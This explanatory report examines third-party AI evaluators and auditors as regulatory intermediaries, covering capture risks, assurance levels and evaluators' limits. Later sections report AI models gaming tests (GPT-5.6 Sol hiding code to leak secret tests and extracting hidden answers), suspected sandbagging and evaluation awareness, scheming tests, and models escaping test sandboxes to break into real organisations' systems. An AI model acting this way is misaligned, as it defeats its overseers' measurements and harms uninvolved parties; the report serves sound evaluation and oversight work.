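# Third-party AI evaluators and auditors as intermediaries between developers, regulators and the public

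## What a regulatory intermediary is, and who assesses AI developers

Third-party AI evaluators are outside organisations that test the most capable AI models or review the evidence a company has gathered about its own. An auditor goes further, checking a company's claims and practices against a stated standard and giving a conclusion that other people can rely on. Both assess developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build "frontier" models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

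Third-party assessment exists because almost nobody outside a developer can see what goes on inside it. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party work still uses only public information and publicly accessible products. These sources often don't show the exact conditions under which a company ran a safety test, whether the result would hold elsewhere, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

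If AI developers published everything, some of the details would help criminals or rivals. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples of what is commercially sensitive. Much of the rest would mean little without an expert to read it. Other industries have handled the same problem by giving a few specialists confidential access and having them report their conclusions. AI developers have begun to do this too, usually through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. Those contracts can give the developer a large say over when an assessment happens, what it covers and what is made public.

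Scholars of regulation call a body in this position a regulatory intermediary. They have studied how such bodies are useful and how they fail in food, finance and factories, and their account fits AI fairly well.

### The regulator, the intermediary and the target

The standard account of regulatory intermediaries is the RIT model, which Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) set out in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*. In ordinary two-party regulation, a regulator (R) makes a rule that a target (T) has to follow. The model adds an intermediary (I) between them. For instance, the US Food and Drug Administration makes food safety rules that companies sending food to the United States have to meet. Because the agency has a limited number of inspectors, it engages private auditors to monitor imports, as the same three scholars note in *Introducing regulatory intermediaries* (2017). The agency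 also empowers a second set of intermediaries, private bodies that accredit the auditors, that is, decide who is fit to audit.

The definitions are deliberately broad. An intermediary is any actor that works with a regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect what a target does. It can be a firm, a charity, a government agency or an international organisation. A regulator is whoever makes the rule, including a private body whose standards have no legal force. This broad definition of a regulator is useful for AI because most of the rules that evaluators have worked with so far came from companies.

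A regulator brings in an intermediary to supply something the regulator lacks, such as enough staff, access to the regulated company, specialised knowledge or credibility. People who distrust both the government and the company may believe a third party that depends on neither. Intermediaries turn vague rules into practical instructions and monitor whether the company complies. Some also enforce the rules, if only by announcing a failure or withdrawing a certificate. They also tell the rule-maker which rules do not work, so that it can change them.

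Sometimes the regulator picks the intermediary. Often the target does, as when a company hires an accounting firm to satisfy a legal requirement. In other cases nobody picks, and a regulator simply makes companies disclose something, expecting campaigners to read it. In a later article, *Enriching the RIT framework*, Abbott and colleagues stress how much depends on the choice of intermediary, because intermediaries have their own goals. A commercial auditor may care only about its fee, while a campaigning charity may want more than the regulator does. A target that pays its assessor and can switch to another can shop for a lenient one. Accreditation, compulsory rotation and the assessor's concern for its reputation reduce that risk but don't remove it. If the regulator pays instead, it gains the influence over the assessor that the target would otherwise have.

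The extreme case is capture, which in the RIT model means that one party dominates another so far that the second can no longer do its regulatory job freely. The familiar version has an industry dominating its regulator. A third party opens more routes:

- The target captures the intermediary, by choosing it, paying it or founding a friendly one. Where several intermediaries compete for business, the target needs to win over only one of them.
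- The intermediary captures the regulator, because it understands the subject better and the regulator ends up following its advice.
- The regulator captures the intermediary and uses it, at worst, to give an impression of action.

An honest intermediary can also make capture harder, since a company would have to win over two bodies that watch each other. But an assessor's presence proves little by itself. Accredited private auditors certified a factory in Karachi shortly before it burned in 2012.

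Kruck (2017), in *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries*, studies credit rating agencies, the firms that grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Regulators wrote the agencies' grades into financial rules, regretted it after the financial crisis, and then largely failed to reduce the agencies' power. Kruck expects the same wherever an intermediary was already strong when the arrangement began, received a lot of authority, and kept it for a long time. The regulator then loses the ability to do the work itself and can find few substitutes. AI evaluators have very little formal authority, so the danger from delegated authority is still small. But substitutes for them are already scarce, and Kruck observes that public bodies struggle most to keep up in technical fields that change quickly.

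### Who the assessors are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) comes up most often. It is a nonprofit that says it studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It first became known for measuring what agents can do, from small code edits to autonomous AI research. More recently it has also studied whether agents might act in ways no human intended, and whether anyone would notice and be able to stop them. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although developers have given it access to models and free use of them.

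Apollo Research works on a narrower problem, scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. In July 2026 it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with OpenAI's other recent models, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. In December 2024 it tested six frontier models and found several capable of scheming when strongly nudged to pursue a goal. Apollo is a specialist research organisation that also markets a monitoring product, Watcher.

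Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, studies how models behave, including rogue agents, child safety and manipulation, and builds open tools so that other researchers can do the same. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with pandemics and biological weapons, tests what models can do in biology. Anthropic lists SecureBio among its evaluators alongside the consulting firm Accenture, so the field no longer consists only of small research groups.

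AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on how AI audits should be done. Miles Brundage, who is based there, is the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which he wrote with staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, among others. Much of the thinking about what auditors should be allowed to do therefore comes from people who might do the auditing. That is no reason to dismiss it, but according to the RIT literature, would-be intermediaries tend to favour rules that create demand for their services.

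Two assessors, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are public bodies. Both began as "AI Safety Institutes", and they test models for the dangers that governments care about most, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named both bodies, METR, Apollo Research and the company Pattern Labs as outside testers it had worked with. It said that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates.

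### From GPT-4 to desks inside the companies

The first entry in METR's list of model evaluations is dated 17 March 2023 and covers OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR was then called ARC Evals and was part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. The next entry came almost seventeen months later. By September 2026 the list had fifteen entries, twelve of which METR had produced in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which anyone can download. An evaluator needs the developer's consent to test a model before release if the developer keeps it on its own servers.

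OpenAI says it has supported such pre-deployment testing since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it coordinated outside assessments of long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently usually examined the finished model shortly before its public release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for months. Such tests also leave out the developer's own monitoring and procedures, on which much of the risk depends.

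Evaluators began to shift from assessing models to assessing the companies that develop them. In February and March 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text of the model's reasoning. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access, and on 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the company.

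OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's team was due to start a six-week stay in early December. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

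### Whose intermediary?

Placing one of these organisations in the RIT model requires knowing whose rule it is helping to apply. The rule currently comes from one of three sources, and the assessor is accountable to a different party in each case.

In the first case, a developer writes its own safety policy, which sets out the dangers it will look for and how it will respond, and later publishes a report arguing that it has the risks under control. The regulator (R) and the target (T) are then the same company. METR (2026) acted as the intermediary in such a case when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research and development. METR published a review and later updated it, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the update. METR had real influence, but it could read the evidence because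 Anthropic let it, and no third party could have ordered a revision if Anthropic had refused.

The RIT model can accommodate self-regulation. In the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, for example, an association of companies makes rules for its own members. Each member has some reason to want the others to behave, since an accident at one plant damages them all. A single company that regulates itself has no fellow members with that interest in its conduct, so when an AI developer does this, the assessor answers only to the developer and the public can only observe.

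A voluntary accord gives a government a weak role. According to Anthropic, companies pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The government is now R, because it can say what it expects and complain if companies don't do it. The developer still finds the assessor and negotiates the terms, so the assessor answers to both, but the developer has more control over it. OpenAI presents its November pilot as a way of keeping its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible but judges that the pilot falls short of Altman's stronger pledge.

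Under a binding law, assessment no longer depends on the developer's goodwill. A legislature can require it and decide who is qualified to do it, what they may see and who receives the findings. The assessor then answers to a public authority, at least on paper, but how much this changes in practice depends on the details of the law. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) compared two European laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, and found that they treat third-party audits differently and allow outsiders different access to data. If a law makes audits compulsory but lets the company choose and pay its auditor, the auditor works for the company as well as answering to the authority. Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to oversee auditors, with the power to take away their accreditation. In RIT terms, that would strengthen the link between the regulator (R) and the intermediary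 (I), which is still the weak one in AI.

One organisation can have more than one of these roles. METR reviews Anthropic's reports by agreement with the company, and also gives technical help to the European AI Office, which supervises the largest models under the AI Act. The government institutes are part of the state, but when no rule requires a developer to invite them to test a model, they depend on its consent much as a nonprofit does.

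### Competence, independence and legitimacy

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), which applies the idea of regulatory intermediaries to AI, identifies two problems with existing AI governance. Governments that try to regulate the technology directly have a technical deficit, meaning that they do not know enough about it and cannot keep pace with it. Leaving governance to industry creates a democratic deficit. Intermediaries are attractive because they might make up for both deficits, but whether they do depends on three properties.

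A competent assessor can find out what its assessment claims to establish. Judging a clean report means asking whether the assessor, with the access and time it had, would have found a problem if there had been one. Anthropic asks its evaluators for expertise in how tests can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) advises auditors to specialise in one or two subfields, which is sensible in a young discipline but means that no single assessor can vouch for a whole company.

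Independence is the freedom to choose questions, reach conclusions and report them without fear of loss or hope of gain from the party assessed. It comes in degrees, and money is only one part of it. An organisation that takes no fee may still depend on the developer for access, computing power or its appointment as assessor. A developer's own safety team may well know more about the model than any outsider, but it is less independent because the developer employs all its members.

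An assessor has legitimacy when others have reason to accept its role and judgment. Skill and honesty do not fully explain why people who will bear a risk should accept the judgment of an assessor they had no part in choosing. Expertise and independence help, and so can a legal mandate or procedures that give the people affected some say. A government institute starts with an advantage because it belongs to a state that answers to voters, while a nonprofit working under a private contract has to earn legitimacy in some other way.

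## Evaluation, review and audit: how much assurance each can give

The confidence an assessment deserves depends partly on what the assessor set out to do. In AI, people use "audit" for at least four jobs: testing a model, reviewing a developer's own risk report, checking a company against a standard, and certifying a company or its product.

Evaluation means measuring what a model can do or tends to do. The British and American government institutes evaluate some models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, the institutes have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Each result applies to the model in the form the institute tested.

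A reviewer starts from the developer's argument. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined the company's methods, test results and descriptions of the safeguards. It also read an unredacted version of a relevant safety document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. A good reviewer can show when the evidence doesn't support the developer's conclusion, but finding what the developer left out is much harder, because the developer wrote most of what the reviewer reads.

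The most prominent AI example of an audit against a standard has been promised but not yet carried out. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so they could choose their auditors before settling what the auditors will check. The pledges set no date for finishing the audits. The White House accord behind them also does not specify who is qualified to do the work or what independence requires, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but two companies could indeed keep the same promise with assessments of very different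 rigour.

Certification ends in a pass that the holder can show to customers. Under AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, testers put an agent through thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents and retest it at least every quarter, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). The accounting firm KPMG has had one of its own agents certified. Such a pass covers the agent, not the developer of the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has audited that model too.

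### What accountants mean by assurance

Accountants call the product of this kind of work assurance. The international auditing handbook's *Glossary* (2009) defines it as a practitioner's conclusion about how a subject measures up against criteria, meant to raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for the subject. By this definition, even a good test gives no assurance if its results go only to the developer.

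The IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards, recognises two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the accountant does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states positively that the accounts are fairly presented. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and accepts a higher risk. Under the standard *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, the conclusion then takes a negative form, such as "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the accounts are wrong.

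An audit of a company's annual accounts gives reasonable assurance, while a review gives only limited assurance. Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, though much of the public takes it for one.

The level of assurance describes how well supported a conclusion is, whatever the conclusion. An auditor could have very high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

### Judging a company by one model

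An assessor who evaluates a model correctly can still be wrong about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one part of something, or a simplified version of it, and treating the result as enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways this happens.

- The assessor looks at the wrong system. Developers run many at once, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The flagship may be the best behaved of them.
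- The system changes after the test. A developer can loosen a filter, rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to a new tool, and the same model may then be easier to misuse.
- Safe parts make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm inside an agent that chains many steps together. The opposite also happens, when strong controls keep a worrying model at low risk.
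- The company protects its public product well and its secrets badly. A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it without any of the safeguards the assessor had tested. At least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to study the whole company, including its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware matters because unexplained computing time might indicate an undisclosed training run. Governance matters partly because it helps an auditor decide what to believe. For example, a risk report deserves less trust if its writers were under pressure to approve a launch.

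Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the entire system.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by how many of these errors it can exclude and how far the auditor has to trust the company. Auditors at AAL-1 or AAL-2 can catch mistakes but will probably miss deliberate deception. Audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 are designed to catch deception as well.

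| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Main evidence | Queries to several versions of the model; its written reasoning; a little internal information; the company's statements | A partial view of the model's workings; samples of training and test logs; internal safety documents; interviews across departments | Full access to all models and training data; records of computing use; authority to examine any system or decision | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware itself; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers |
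| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major training runs that the company did not disclose | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
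| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware suppliers | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| Who does it | One organisation or a small team | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors where needed | Several accredited auditors, under an oversight body | Accredited lead auditors and several independent teams, probably with government involvement |
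| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". Technology is a more serious obstacle than cost for the higher levels. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was infeasible, but suggested that with significant investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They developed AAL-4 with arms control in mind, since the United States and China might one day need to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

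AAL-1 corresponds roughly to the accountants' limited assurance. Its sample conclusion has the same negative form, stating that the auditors found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues equate AAL-2 with reasonable assurance, but the comparison is only approximate because financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules shared across the profession, whereas AI auditors have no accepted criteria detailed enough to apply.

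Independence requirements are also stricter at higher levels. AAL-1 requires little more than the usual conflict-of-interest disclosures. An AAL-2 auditor should also not depend on one client for its revenue, and its staff should observe a waiting period before moving between auditor and developer. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They called AAL-1 "the peak of current practices in AI" when they wrote, and most outside assessment fell short of it. The deepest work by METR and Apollo Research that they knew of involved:

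- tests through the developer's programming interface, some of them on versions of the model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals;
- access to the model's written reasoning;
- a limited set of internal documents and a single staff interview;
- private statements from the company that certain things were true.

The paper counts METR's review of the sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. It also concedes that some other fields would not call work at this level an audit, and it says elsewhere that frontier AI auditing, as it defines the term, does not yet exist. An accountant would probably call AAL-1 work a review, which would give the public a better idea of what to expect than "audit" does.

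Some of the embedded arrangements of late 2026 are also hard to place on a single scale, because evaluators can spend months on an engagement and still do only shallow work, or can study a model in depth but barely look at the company that develops it.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives novices no meaningful help in making a biological weapon.

At AAL-1, a small team gets a few weeks with the model. The team asks the model its own biology questions, first with the filters that block dangerous requests switched on and then with them off, and a few specialists try to get more out of it. They also read an overview of the safeguards. At best, they can say that they found no evidence of meaningful help in the time they had. They can't rule out that a more skilful tester would have got further. They also take the company's word on much else, including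 how it trained the model.

AAL-2 auditors would repeat a sample of the company's own biology tests and ask whether it had published only the flattering results. They would look for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, read the record of the decision to release it, and interview the people involved. They would also use a statistical signature to check that the model on sale is the one they examined. They could then state positively that the company's results hold up and that it followed its own release procedure. But if the company had also supplied a customer with a version that has weaker safeguards, and that version fell outside the sample, the auditors would not know about it.

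At AAL-3, auditors ask whether anything the company has built gives such help. They can see every major training run and deployment, and they check the company's account of its computing use for gaps. Their conclusion also covers the company's other models, and it lapses automatically when something important changes. A determined sceptic could still object that the company might have tampered with the monitoring.

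AAL-4 auditors assume that the company will cheat if it can. Several teams with no shared dependencies inspect its data centres at short notice, test samples of the hardware for tampering and try to break their own verification methods. The auditors could then say that the claim stands even if the company has been trying to hide a dangerous model. Only an evasion method that no one had thought of would be likely to defeat them.

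This extra access mostly addresses doubts about the company's honesty and thoroughness. It does less to settle whether anyone's biology tests measure real help to a novice. If the tests are poor, an AAL-4 auditor could establish beyond serious doubt that the company ran them honestly and still be wrong about the danger.

### What developers say outside assessment is for

In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, described three functions in the fourth report of its series *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

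Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might repeat a test whose result fell just below a danger threshold, or check whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving ability. The assessor might also review the whole argument from test results to the decision to release. The Forum acknowledges that this last check is limited, because documents describe how the developer intended its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

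To assess robustness, the assessor uses different methods from the developer's. The Forum gives METR's tests of autonomous research and Apollo's tests for scheming as examples, and also includes attempts to break a model's safeguards as a criminal would. The developer's conclusion becomes more believable if several independent groups reach it using different methods.

Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff that it lacks, as when biosecurity specialists design a test for its internal use. This can make a model safer, but it gives outsiders no assurance in the accountants' sense, because the specialists are helping to produce the developer's evidence. It can also hinder later assurance. Desai gives the example of a firm whose objectivity is doubtful because it evaluates safety controls it helped to design.

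Both the Forum and Brundage and colleagues think that outside assessment should add to a developer's internal safety work, not replace it, and that qualified assessors are scarce. They differ on substance and also in scope, since the Forum's report expressly leaves out "broader AI auditing practices" and focuses on models and their safeguards.

One disagreement is over who controls the assessment. In the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes, based on what is most likely to produce useful results. The developer knows its models best, and a badly timed test wastes everyone's effort, but the same discretion would let a developer avoid an assessment it expected to go badly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the inquiry if they find something troubling.

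They also differ on access. The Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and model weights. Brundage and colleagues accept that these are sensitive, but would protect them with secure rooms, monitored devices and legal penalties for leaks, and would give assessors more access to the company as the level of assurance rises. If the developer decides what is "necessary" under the Forum's rule, the assessor will find it hard to discover anything the developer has chosen to hide, and the assessment cannot reach AAL-3.

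Finally, they disagree about who counts as an outsider. The Forum allows a developer's own employees to do some open-ended assessments, provided they are sufficiently independent of the teams whose work they examine. Brundage and colleagues reject this. They think an internal audit department may have some independence from the people who build the products, but not enough to give the public credible assurance by itself.

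## Competence: whether evaluators can measure what matters

An assessor with full access to a developer and no conflict of interest could still fail to establish what it claims to. Competence takes technical skill, valid methods, and enough people, time and computing power. The leading AI evaluators have plenty of skill. Their methods are weaker, because in 2026 models' capabilities began to exceed what the tests can measure. The evaluators are also few compared with the amount of work that governments and companies now want from them.

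### Technical skill

Outside evaluators show their competence most clearly when they find faults that the developer missed, and METR has done this at two companies. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, also found new weaknesses in three weeks.

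Evaluators with enough expertise can also find weaknesses in a developer's reasoning. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was very low. That finding does not show that the claim is false.

Expertise helps less when nobody knows how to interpret the evidence. METR had far deeper access than evaluators usually get when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Yet much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure what to make of it, so a more skilled outside evaluator might have done no better.

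### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR is best known for measuring a model's "time horizon", which expresses what the model can do in terms of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR runs an AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a human, and has paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a professional two hours, however quickly the model itself works.

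In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in this way before its release. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw text of the model's reasoning, and a guide to setting the model up in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. It also updated its answers to a METR safety questionnaire.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model gets a better result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions, and the code revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

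The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR's tasks also can't support reliable estimates above about 16 hours. Only the lowest of the three estimates was below that limit, and even its interval extended well above it. METR concluded that none of the numbers was a robust measurement of what Sol could do.

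There is no obviously right way to score such runs. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Another evaluator could therefore get a different figure for the same model by phrasing the tasks differently.

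Cheating had distorted METR's results before, but much less. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR first estimated a time horizon of roughly 13 hours for the earlier GPT-5.4, then cut it to about 6 after human reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating. The treatment of cheating changed that estimate by a factor of about two, compared with more than twenty for Sol.

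METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, would not make fully automated AI research possible, and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This judgment was reasonable but much weaker than a measurement, because some of the evidence came from the company under assessment and a past trend cannot show whether a new model departs from it.

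METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring. Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and told METR about it, which suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. But that inference holds only while models are bad at hiding what they do. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection, and that conventional testing before release couldn't show whether it had.

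METR has since changed what it tests. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget and an exercise in judging conceptual arguments. It called the evaluation preliminary. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Their new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models have to design new evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful.

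A task like that has no hidden answer for a model to extract, but experts have to mark it, which takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement. Long tasks are also expensive to prepare, because each human attempt at a 100-hour task takes about 100 hours of a professional's time. And the tasks don't stay difficult for long. On METR's original trend, the time horizon of the best models doubled every four months, so tasks four times as long as the best model can manage would be within reach eight months later.

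### Evaluation awareness

A model can also spoil a test without cheating if it recognises, or appears to recognise, that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness. The model may, for example, hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when given information that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third task. However, in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it would behave as intended). The figure was 0% in comparison runs. OpenAI reports both findings and treats the signs of suspicion as a reason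 to interpret the high scores cautiously.

A calculation shows how much the suspicion that a model recognises tests can weaken a clean result. Suppose a safe model always passes a test, while a dangerous model that doesn't recognise the test passes 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by ten. If the dangerous model instead recognises the test half the time, and always behaves well when it does, it will pass 55% of the time, and a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.8. If it recognises every test, a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

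GPT-5.5 may not have been hiding anything, because a model that suspects it is being tested can behave just as well when it isn't. But the evaluator can't tell from the score whether it does.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports Apollo's finding that Sol voiced suspicion of being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have noticed tests less often, or it may have noticed them without writing it down. METR saw substantial situational awareness in the same model, including reasoning about the test environment, so it would be rash to assume that Sol noticed less. Apollo Research lists evaluation awareness as one of three main reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. Evaluators can partly get around this problem by studying records of how a model behaves in real work, but most of those records are available only to the developer.

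### People, money and computing power

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialist nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. They put METR at about 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart had substantially less.

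The best-known evaluators have grown richer since then. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of around $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. In November 2025, it named 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy teams. The six people Apollo is sending to OpenAI would have been 30% to 40% of Apollo's staff at the start of the year.

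Brundage and colleagues say that outside assessors generally work with a fraction of the staff, computing power and specialised tools available to developers. The number of test runs gives a rough idea of the gap. One METR time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, while Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs when it re-examined its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026.

Computing power matters because a model may do better if it can work for longer. In a simulated hacking exercise, the UK institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget, according to OpenAI. An evaluator limited to the smaller budget would have underestimated the danger, because criminals or governments with more money could get better results from the model.

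Staff time also limits what evaluators can measure. METR's time-horizon evaluations take at least one to two weeks, because staff have to set up access, work out how to get the model's best performance, repair broken tasks and check suspicious successes by hand. METR says it skips some models for lack of capacity. At one point it had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. Developers often add to the time pressure by allowing only short testing windows.

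More money will not quickly produce more evaluators. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills to staff the strongest schemes legislators have proposed. One such proposal, in Massachusetts, would have independent organisations get advance access to models, question the companies and regularly assess their compliance and risks. Training enough people may take longer than many expect.

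A shortage of qualified evaluators can weaken a rule even if every company follows it. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise independent external evaluations, but only as far as they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues think the field could probably expand to cover all developers at the lower levels of assurance, but could not meet demand if every developer wanted the highest level immediately.

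### When the test does harm

To find out how well a model can hack, an evaluator has to let it attack something, often with some of its safeguards switched off. This is only safe if the model can't reach real targets.

In July 2026 Anthropic searched its past cybersecurity tests for cases where its models had got onto the internet from environments that should have been sealed. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken out of such an environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. All three involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, a company that builds and helps to run such tests for developers.

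Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models mostly assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise, and they broke in with basic techniques.

The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither company knew of the open connection until the review in July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have exposed the problem sooner. These are basic precautions, so both companies fell short in competence.

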